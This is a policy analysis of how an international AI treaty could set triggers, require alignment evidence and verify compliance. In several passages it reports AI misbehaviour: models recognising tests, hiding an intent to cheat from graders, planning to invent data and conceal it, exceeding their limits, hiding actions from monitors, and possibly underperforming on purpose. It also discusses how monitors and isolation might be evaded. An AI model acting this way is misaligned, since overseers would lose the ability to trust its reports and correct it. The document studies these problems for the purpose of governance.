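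Developers can also improve a model's results without further training, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, and no training limit covers this. A model with 100 billion active parameters can write ten million tokens of reasoning for about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of MIRI's ceiling on training. A treaty could restrict how people run models, but Scher and colleagues avoid that because it would require more invasive controls and because they want to stop dangerous models from being built at all.

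### Hardware, developer size and type of research

A trigger based on hardware takes effect before training starts. Biden's order required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and had fast internal networks. About 100,000 H100 chips can reach that speed, enough to train a model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations in roughly a month. The threshold in MIRI's draft is 16 chips, more than 6,000 times lower. Those 16 chips would need about two years to reach the amount of computation at which the draft bans training, which is why it leaves them unmonitored.

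Hardware triggers also cover computers that do no AI training. Weather agencies and militaries own large clusters, and intelligence services would be especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors determine what theirs are used for. Chip tracking could provide evidence of a cluster's use, but it would not overcome that reluctance.

Company size is easier to check. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups and universities. A revenue test seems sensible for national rules on paperwork, but it would be a poor main trigger for a treaty because a secret government laboratory may have no revenue.

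Triggers based on the type of research are the hardest to apply. MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training across many small sites. The treaty's technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under supervision, or banned. Research on specific applications would remain unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities.

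Researchers often cannot know in advance whether a method will be useful beyond one application. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation, which an official would probably have approved as a specific application. The draft gives inspectors an easier task during supervised training, because they can check the code against a list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

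### Triggers based on tested capability

Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Biden's order described the abilities that worried its drafters, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks and evading human control through deception. The order used compute as a temporary measure until officials could define the technical conditions.

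Prediction is difficult partly because some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Smaller versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Critics argue that such jumps come from the scoring method, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. They may be right, but for many dangers the exact result matters. A nearly correct cyber attack still fails, so a regulator who tracked only successful attacks would get little warning.

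Tests can also understate what a model can do, especially if it detects that it is being tested, and developers have a motive to make this worse. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, whereas using less compute normally makes the model less capable.

Inspectors could detect a model's abilities sooner by testing saved copies at set intervals during training, and MIRI's draft lets the technical body request such copies. But if abilities develop quickly between two tests, the second may still come too late. Even a model that passes may exceed the treaty's threshold months later, when somebody fine-tunes it or gives it better tools.

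### Combining triggers

The EU uses compute as a first filter. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, and can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power matters most for distilled models, which a compute filter alone would miss.

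Whether a rule joins two triggers with "and" or "or" makes a large difference to which systems it covers. California requires high compute *and* high revenue for its heaviest duties, so a developer that falls short on either avoids them. The EU's rule covers models with high compute *or* equivalent capabilities, which includes more systems but leaves more to officials' discretion. For light duties such as reporting, "or" is the better choice, because an unnecessary report does little damage compared with what a missed model could do.

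People disagree about whether compute alone should be enough to stop a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute as the trigger for a pause because the number is clear and available early. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it only as a reason for closer scrutiny. The choice depends on how much one trusts the later tests of a model's abilities. If the tests are reliable, a halt based on compute alone would stop many harmless models for no benefit. But if they miss dangerous abilities, using compute only to decide which models to test would let some dangerous models through with official approval.

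The EU's definition of a capable model would also need to change before a treaty could use it. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones available, so some models will always meet the definition, however safe or dangerous they are. A treaty meant to prevent catastrophe needs an absolute standard, such as a stated level of success at finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software. Someone would have to keep that standard up to date, as with a compute limit.

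### Defining superintelligence in law

A ban on superintelligence has to define it before anyone has built it. Miotti defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". This leaves open how to count domains and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. His draft also bans "artificial general intelligence", which it defines as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A lawyer could argue that today's frontier models already meet that definition.

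MIRI's draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so governments do not have to test for it. This makes cases much easier to prove, but it would also cover a company that trained an oversized weather model without authorisation. Missing a real superintelligence would be more dangerous. If a new method produced one with less than the permitted compute, the presumption would not apply, and the system would be running while governments argued about what it could do.

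Negotiators might be able to leave the term undefined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, which has caused few problems because inspectors count nuclear material. An AI treaty could likewise apply its detailed rules to chips, training runs and test results. But a compute limit, unlike the nuclear inspectors' figures, would have to keep falling, and to decide how far to lower it, officials would need some idea of what they were trying to prevent.

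## What a treaty could require developers to show about alignment

A treaty clause requiring that covered AI systems "shall be aligned" would be hard to verify, because there is no accepted way to measure alignment. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count chips, but they cannot measure how far a model pursues its developer's goals, and scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. In practice, researchers study whether a model behaves as intended, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This research agenda has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

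A treaty could therefore ask for evidence about behaviour, or about what developers do. Drafters can choose from at least five kinds of duty.

| Kind of duty | Sample clause | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Each Party shall ensure that frontier AI systems in its territory act within the limits their developers have set." | No recorded breach of those limits |
| Process | "Each developer shall test for misaligned behaviour at every stage of training, record the results, and name a senior officer who approves the next stage." | Test records, logs and signatures |
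| Specified tests | "No developer may deploy a model unless it completes the 3,000 trials in Annex A without a prohibited action." | Results from a supervised run of the tests |
| Safety case | "No developer may begin a covered training run until the Reviewer has accepted a written safety case for it." | The argument, its supporting data and the reviewer's written acceptance |
| Banned practice | "No developer may reward or penalise a model in training for the content of its written reasoning." | Training code, and logs of what the graders could see |

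A developer could satisfy any of these clauses with an unsafe model, though some make it harder than others.

### Promising a result or following a procedure

An outcome clause works best after an accident. When OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody needed a theory of alignment to see that they had exceeded their limits. Before an accident, the only evidence of compliance is that nobody has recorded a breach, and a developer can avoid recording one by setting vague limits or keeping poor logs.

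An outcome clause would also penalise developers for disclosing misbehaviour. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes reports of six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. Under an outcome clause, the reports would be admissions of six violations, while a company that never looked for misbehaviour would have a clean record.

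Some laws already impose process duties, such as the EU AI Act's testing and reporting rules for the most capable models. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that these rules generally don't cover internal research models or testing before market release. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the EU's and California's rules in mind, and the framework covers externally deployed models but only some risks from internal use. A treaty would need to apply the duties from the start of training.

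Such duties can be precise. After the July incident, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. An inspector could check this by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the pause. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

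But a developer could choose weak tests and approve every stage. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that the problem lay in the companies' culture, deeper than specific rules or new laws. The blogger Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that determined people can game any rule, though he still wants rules. Inspectors cannot measure culture, but they could ask developers when a safety objection last delayed a training run.

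### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A clause that specifies tests looks more objective because it produces a number. Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

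The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 tasks. If people gave it a million tasks a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day.

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support a similar claim of one failure in a billion tasks, an AI developer would need three billion tests without a failure. Running these tests would take 5,700 copies of the model a year if each test took a minute, but more than 1,400 years if each took a day, as some agent tasks do.

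A developer can pass the 3,000 tests by chance if it tries enough versions of a model. If 20 versions each fail once in 1,000 tasks on average, each has only a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer could then submit that version without disclosing the others. To prevent this, a treaty would have to require a record of every attempt.

Fixing failures causes a similar problem. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the developer fixes that failure and runs the same tests again, a clean result may show only that the model has learned to pass the one test it failed. The annex would need to require new tests for each attempt.

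The tests must also be independent. Annex A might contain 100 scenarios with 30 rewordings of each. If the model treats every rewording of a scenario the same way, the developer has in effect run 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3%.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks, which employees began using internally. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new ones.

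### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, makes this assumption harder to defend. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to estimate how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of tests from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models about testing, the study measured whether they could recognise a test, not how often they do so unprompted.

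Anthropic used an automated auditor to put its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model through a range of invented situations. In about 13% of the transcripts, the model wrote, unprompted, that it might be in a test. That is a minimum for how often it suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without writing it down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the network that they associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

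In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as withholding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. But by altering the model's written reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

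By 2026, models' ability to recognize tests was disrupting outside reviews. When Apollo tested a Claude 4.6 model for Anthropic, the model remarked on the testing so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. OpenAI has also seen models reason more about feedback and oversight, which it calls "metagaming", in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

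The effect on the upper bound can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well when it does. The developer then sees failures only in the remaining tests, so the bound on the failure rate in ordinary use becomes:

3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *a*))

If the model recognises 13% of 3,000 tests, the bound rises only slightly, to about 1.15 in 1,000. If it recognises 90%, the bound is 1 in 100. If it recognises them all, the clean results provide no evidence about ordinary use. Nobody knows what share of tests, *a*, any current model recognises, and a model may be most likely to recognise the tests that most tempt it to misbehave.

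Evaluators can remove clues that a model could use to detect a test, and a treaty could require them to keep the tests secret from the developer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the tests. Inspectors would also need enough access to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

### How a safety case works

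A safety case lets a developer combine several kinds of evidence. Safety-critical industries used the method before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The developer starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones, until each is supported by evidence that a reviewer can examine. The developer must also state its assumptions.

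Apollo's latest work at OpenAI follows this pattern. In November 2026 Apollo agreed to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert;
- strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring subversion out;
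- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If monitors could not detect a model's reasoning about subversion, clean test results and a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence of alignment. A reviewer should therefore spend the most time on the claim that monitors can detect such reasoning.

A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to attempt it. For much more capable systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. Inability gets harder to show as models improve. In 2024, Anthropic worked through a hypothetical case in which the developer could not rule out that its model was able to do badly on capability tests on purpose. Poor test results would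 then no longer show inability, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards or on alignment itself.

Combined safeguards can be weaker than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose a model's isolation fails in one attempt out of 100, and monitors miss one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 1,000 attempts. But a model capable enough to escape may also be able to evade the monitors, in which case the rate could be close to one in 100. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

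A safety case can also be wrong and still be accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that an independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. An AI developer that has already decided to train its next model will be tempted to write a safety case that likewise assumes the model is safe.

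The reviewer also needs a standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A treaty would have to specify which risks are unacceptable, or the reviewer would decide that too.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines on what a safety case for reinforcement learning should contain, but they do not cover internal or external deployment. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

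According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating and to adjust automated graders to penalise it. It also wants developers to track whether a model recognises tests, and to set a level at which this blocks further progress. They should use saved copies of the model from the training run to attack its isolation and find gaps. A live monitoring system should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can edit, so that investigators can rely on them.

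The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. The guidelines also provide for written dissent, investigations after incidents and publication of the findings.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi says that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give the board and technical staff a say in approval, and would count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would be especially useful in a treaty. Whether an escape succeeds depends on the safeguards as well as the model, so the number of attempts is better evidence of how the model is inclined to behave.

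The guidelines differ most from the sample clause in letting OpenAI's own managers decide whether to accept the case. All three approvers work for a company that loses money when a run is late. Negotiators could borrow most of the contents, but they would need a reviewer who does not answer to the developer.

### Banning a training practice

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitors can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it for writing that it intended to cheat. The model learned to stop mentioning the intention but kept cheating. A ban on grading the reasoning during training is meant to keep it reliable as evidence of what a model intends.

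The ban is easier to check than the other duties because it concerns what the developer did, which can be checked in logs without measuring alignment. OpenAI's September guidelines already contain the same rule.

Companies have accidentally broken the rule against letting graders read a model's chain of thought during training. OpenAI discovered that this had happened in some of the training of its recent models, and at Anthropic it happened in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that OpenAI's lapse had not made the reasoning harder to monitor. A treaty that required developers to destroy every affected model would discourage them from looking for such mistakes. Requiring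 developers to report and investigate them seems more sensible.

A developer could obey the ban and still train a dangerous model. It might reward the model for cheating on training tasks, or train it on flawed examples that make it misbehave in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment. A list of banned practices can include only the mistakes researchers have already identified.

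### What developers claim, and who has checked

Developers usually publish a system card with each frontier model, describing the model's abilities, the tests run on it and its known problems. Their claims about alignment have become fairly modest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company therefore depends heavily on isolation during research and conducts frontier training without live internet access. It now uses safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and again before public release.

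OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own tests showed that the model was worse aligned than its predecessor. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that alignment tests can be useful when they find a fault, but not that a model with clean results is safe.

Developers do most of the checking themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists the bodies that reviewed serious risks at three companies, and all were part of the companies' own governance. Outside checks are growing, but the companies set the terms. Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and METR, Transluce and Goodfire will do other parts of the assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because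 it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

Zvi welcomes the four assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI could also decline to renew the arrangement. A treaty could give reviewers access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

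### Are alignment duties premature?

There is a strong argument for waiting before writing alignment requirements into a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that ideal coordination might depend on international approval of safety cases. But it mainly analyses limits on training compute, because the field's "underdeveloped understanding" of AI safety made such approval difficult to discuss. MIRI's draft treaty, which also has Scher as its first author, relies on compute limits too.

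*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that developers' policies did not rigorously justify their numerical thresholds or clearly assign accountability for assessments that missed a danger. If a treaty adopted such thresholds, a developer could defend a dangerous model by citing its official pass.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's contributors add that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests did not detect that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the model endorsed some users' unhealthy behaviour. In a competition the same year, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems.

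But the same researchers also describe much that already works. Nearly all developers run capability evaluations, although the rigour varies greatly. Engineers know how to build secure facilities where outsiders could test a model without being able to steal it, though few exist. Established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. So a treaty could improve safety just by requiring all developers to do what the careful ones already do. However, the contributors took part as individuals and describe their work as a scientific agenda, not a policy document, so a government that cited it as international agreement on particular duties would be claiming too much.

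Supporters of early duties point out that developers can produce evidence before anyone agrees on a pass mark. OpenAI is among them. It wants international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that the company would press for mandatory safety rules in the United States. OpenAI has also proposed requiring CAISI, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models. But CAISI would only recommend safeguards and could "not approve or block" a deployment, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI would benefit from a reviewer that cannot block its models, though the reviewer would still collect evidence that outsiders do not have today.

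The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The strongest objections are to treating test results as permission to build or release a model. They do not apply to requiring developers to keep logs, record every test attempt, report how often a model mentions being tested, or disclose incidents. The ozone treaties offer a precedent for starting with information, since governments promised research and data in 1985 and set limits two years later.

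What developers may do in the meantime remains in dispute. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe through decades of regulation and technical progress. It acknowledges that people who fear a loss of control cannot accept learning from accidents in this way. To them, a treaty that only collected evidence would record the approach of a disaster without preventing it, while people who think the danger is remote would see a halt as giving up a lot for little benefit. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment". A treaty could require the same pause, but someone would have to decide how much evidence was enough to end it.

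### Whose intentions count

Alignment is relative to the developer's intentions, so a model that helped its developer make a nerve agent would count as aligned. A treaty must therefore also limit what developers may intend, and governments disagree about those limits. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A model that met one government's standard might well fail the other's, and better testing would not settle which standard was right.

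The Singapore AI Safety Institute's contributors call disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", although they note that people accept procedures such as voting to deal with it. An AI treaty could avoid most of this disagreement by listing a few behaviours that no developer wants from a model: leaving a test environment, disabling a monitor, lying to its operator about its actions, or resisting shutdown. Laboratories in China and the United States could run the same tests for these behaviours while giving their models quite different political values.

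For behavior that the common list doesn't cover, the treaty could require each developer to publish a specification of how its models should behave and test the models against it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents. A developer might write a specification so permissive that its models meet it easily, so the common list would have to apply whatever the specification allowed.

A rule that humans must be able to stop a system leaves open who counts as the operator, which could be the company's engineers, their government or an international inspector. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for future ones. Such a model might refuse to help a government that ordered its own laboratory to break the treaty.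 Many governments would probably accept these models for civilian use but exempt their armed forces, whose projects would worry the other parties most.

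## Checking that states comply

Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the two draft treaties, would occupy 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a little over three months at the speed they reach in large training runs. The chips would cost about $900 million at 2023 prices and draw about 30 megawatts. A project of that size leaves plenty of evidence, but inspectors would learn something different from each kind.

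*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives inspectors four questions to answer: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the developer used its known data centres for anything else, and whether anybody has a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat will do so in whichever of these areas inspectors are least able to check.

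| Trace | What an inspector could observe | What it would prove | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, chips in their racks | Who owns the chips and where they are | Researchers already trace owners; an international registry is only a proposal |
| Site | Cooling equipment, power demand | That a large computing facility exists | In use |
| Network traffic | How much data moves, or what it contains | Whether chips are training a model together, or doing the declared work | Small prototypes |
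| Stored records | Logged work, rerun on other computers | That the sampled declarations are true | Designs and partial prototypes |
| Staff | Interviews and reports from insiders | That somebody knows of a breach, if other evidence agrees | In use in other fields |

### Finding the chips and the site

Chips are the best place to start, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that officials could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could halt production as a last resort. A registry would list each chip's owner and location and record every transfer.

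Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs like the example at once.

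Inspectors could keep a chip registry accurate by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. A newer idea is for each chip to report its location by sending signed replies to servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's request must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of that server. The method would reveal only a chip's general location, which owners might prefer, but it depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Neither inspections nor location reports show what the chips are being used for.

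A large site also gives off a lot of heat, so data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, usually have cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, so the example run should be visible. But a site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

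Electricity records can confirm that a site draws constant power, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a cluster of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

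### Network traffic

Training produces far more network traffic inside a data centre than running a finished model does. Developers spread a large training run over many copies of the model, each working on different data, and the copies must exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. Copies that answer users' questions do not need to communicate with one another.

Each copy of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would have to send and receive about 1.3 trillion bytes of corrections per training step. At one step every ten seconds, that is more than 10<sup>11</sup> bytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs only about 10<sup>6</sup> bytes a second.

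Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two linked machines with two chips each. It averaged about a gigabyte a second in training and 10 kilobytes a second when the model was generating text. A cap of one megabyte a second would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, while still letting the machines produce text, images and video. Image generation came fairly close to the cap, at 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded it. Training under the cap would still have been too slow with a method that cut the traffic about a hundredfold.

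This prototype is useful, but the researchers used older chips and small models. Their scheme would also rely on the operator to supply the measurements, which a rival government could not simply trust. The researchers expect the main threat to come from better methods of training over slow connections.

A cap limits only how much data moves. A network tap copies the data, or a sample of it, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared. Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026) have built prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a site's connections to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data that passes, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes and the operator keeps the data, but inspectors can later demand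 the data behind any hash. Both sides watch the device through splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other.

The designers had not built the hardware when they published. Their device would not prevent secret work inside the data centre, and aims only to keep the results from getting out. They calculate that in the worst case a one-terabyte model could still leave a very large site in under three days, and they make fixing this the priority for further work. For taps on the links between the chips themselves, Cankaya questions in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* whether manufacturers could make enough in time.

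### Checking a sample of the records

Rerunning three months of work would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would check only a sample. The developer would log each piece of work and give the inspectors hashes of the logs, so any later change to the logs would be detectable. The inspectors would then choose records at random, rerun that work on computers both sides trust, and compare the results.

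The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tests of a model. If a fraction *f* of the records breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of records show a violation, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). The total number of records hardly affects this chance, so the method is practical even at a huge site. Rarer violations need larger samples.

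Inspectors need to check more records at larger sites, because a run of a given size is a smaller share of the site's work. One per cent of the example run is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaties. If each record covers the same amount of computing, 300 checks would probably catch a disguised run of that size. At a site with a million chips, the same run could take up only 0.03% of the work over the same period, so inspectors would need about 10,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

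All of this assumes that the records are complete. Inspectors cannot check work that was never recorded, so 300 clean checks are no evidence about it. They would need a separate estimate of the chips' total work, for instance from power meters. Even if that estimate and the declared work agreed to within 5%, the difference could be as much as 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the example run, five times the ceiling. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors will be imprecise, and think such sensors suit an agreement whose parties can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

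Checks will also produce false alarms, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs and hardware sometimes fails. If one honest record in 1,000 failed its check, a sample of 300 honest records would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, that an agreement would quickly collapse if the parties treated every technical fault as a breach. But the checks would deter cheating much less if a government could always blame a fault.

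Under the draft, the parties would therefore agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. One step could be to check more records. In 3,000 more records, faults alone would cause about three mismatches. If another 1% of the records were false, there would be about 33.

### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips could generate some of the reports. A chip with a feature called secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software could log every job and sign the log. Inspectors would learn more from these logs than from any outside sensor. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced related security features.

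A government under inspection controls the building that houses its AI chips, and its own companies may have designed the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chip security features would withstand such an opponent. They cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies that became known in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise lists on-chip metering among the tools that do not yet exist at "governance grade".

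Cryptographic proofs might one day make both trusted chips and reruns unnecessary. A developer would attach a mathematical proof that a result came from the declared model and data, without revealing either. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures where the computational overhead of these proofs arises and lists seven problems that engineers still have to solve before the method is practical.

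### What staff could reveal

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these people might reveal a forbidden training run, deliberately or by giving inconsistent answers in an interview.

A treaty could make whistleblowing more likely. Companies could let staff see, in confidence, what their employer had declared. Inspectors could meet employees regularly, so that whistleblowers would not attract attention by asking for a meeting. They could also reward employees who report breaches. None of this needs new technology, but nobody knows how often it would work. Reports would need other evidence to support them, and a lack of reports would prove little if employees were afraid to speak. There may also be fewer witnesses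 as AI systems take over more of the work.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, so other parties have to decide whether to believe it. Countries without large agencies would depend on those of the United States or China.

### Six layers of evidence

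Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. In principle, each could answer all four of their questions by itself:

1. Security features in the AI chips make them log and sign what they do.
2. Network taps capture the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure quantities such as power use, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work.
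4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report breaches.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for breaches by their own methods.

The paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, calls the layers "largely independent". Independence matters because six independent layers that each caught half of all breaches would together catch 98%. The independence of the last three looks doubtful, since a government could weaken all of them at once by telling only a small, loyal group about a secret project. But people can strengthen the technical layers, because tampering with chips or sensors takes accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

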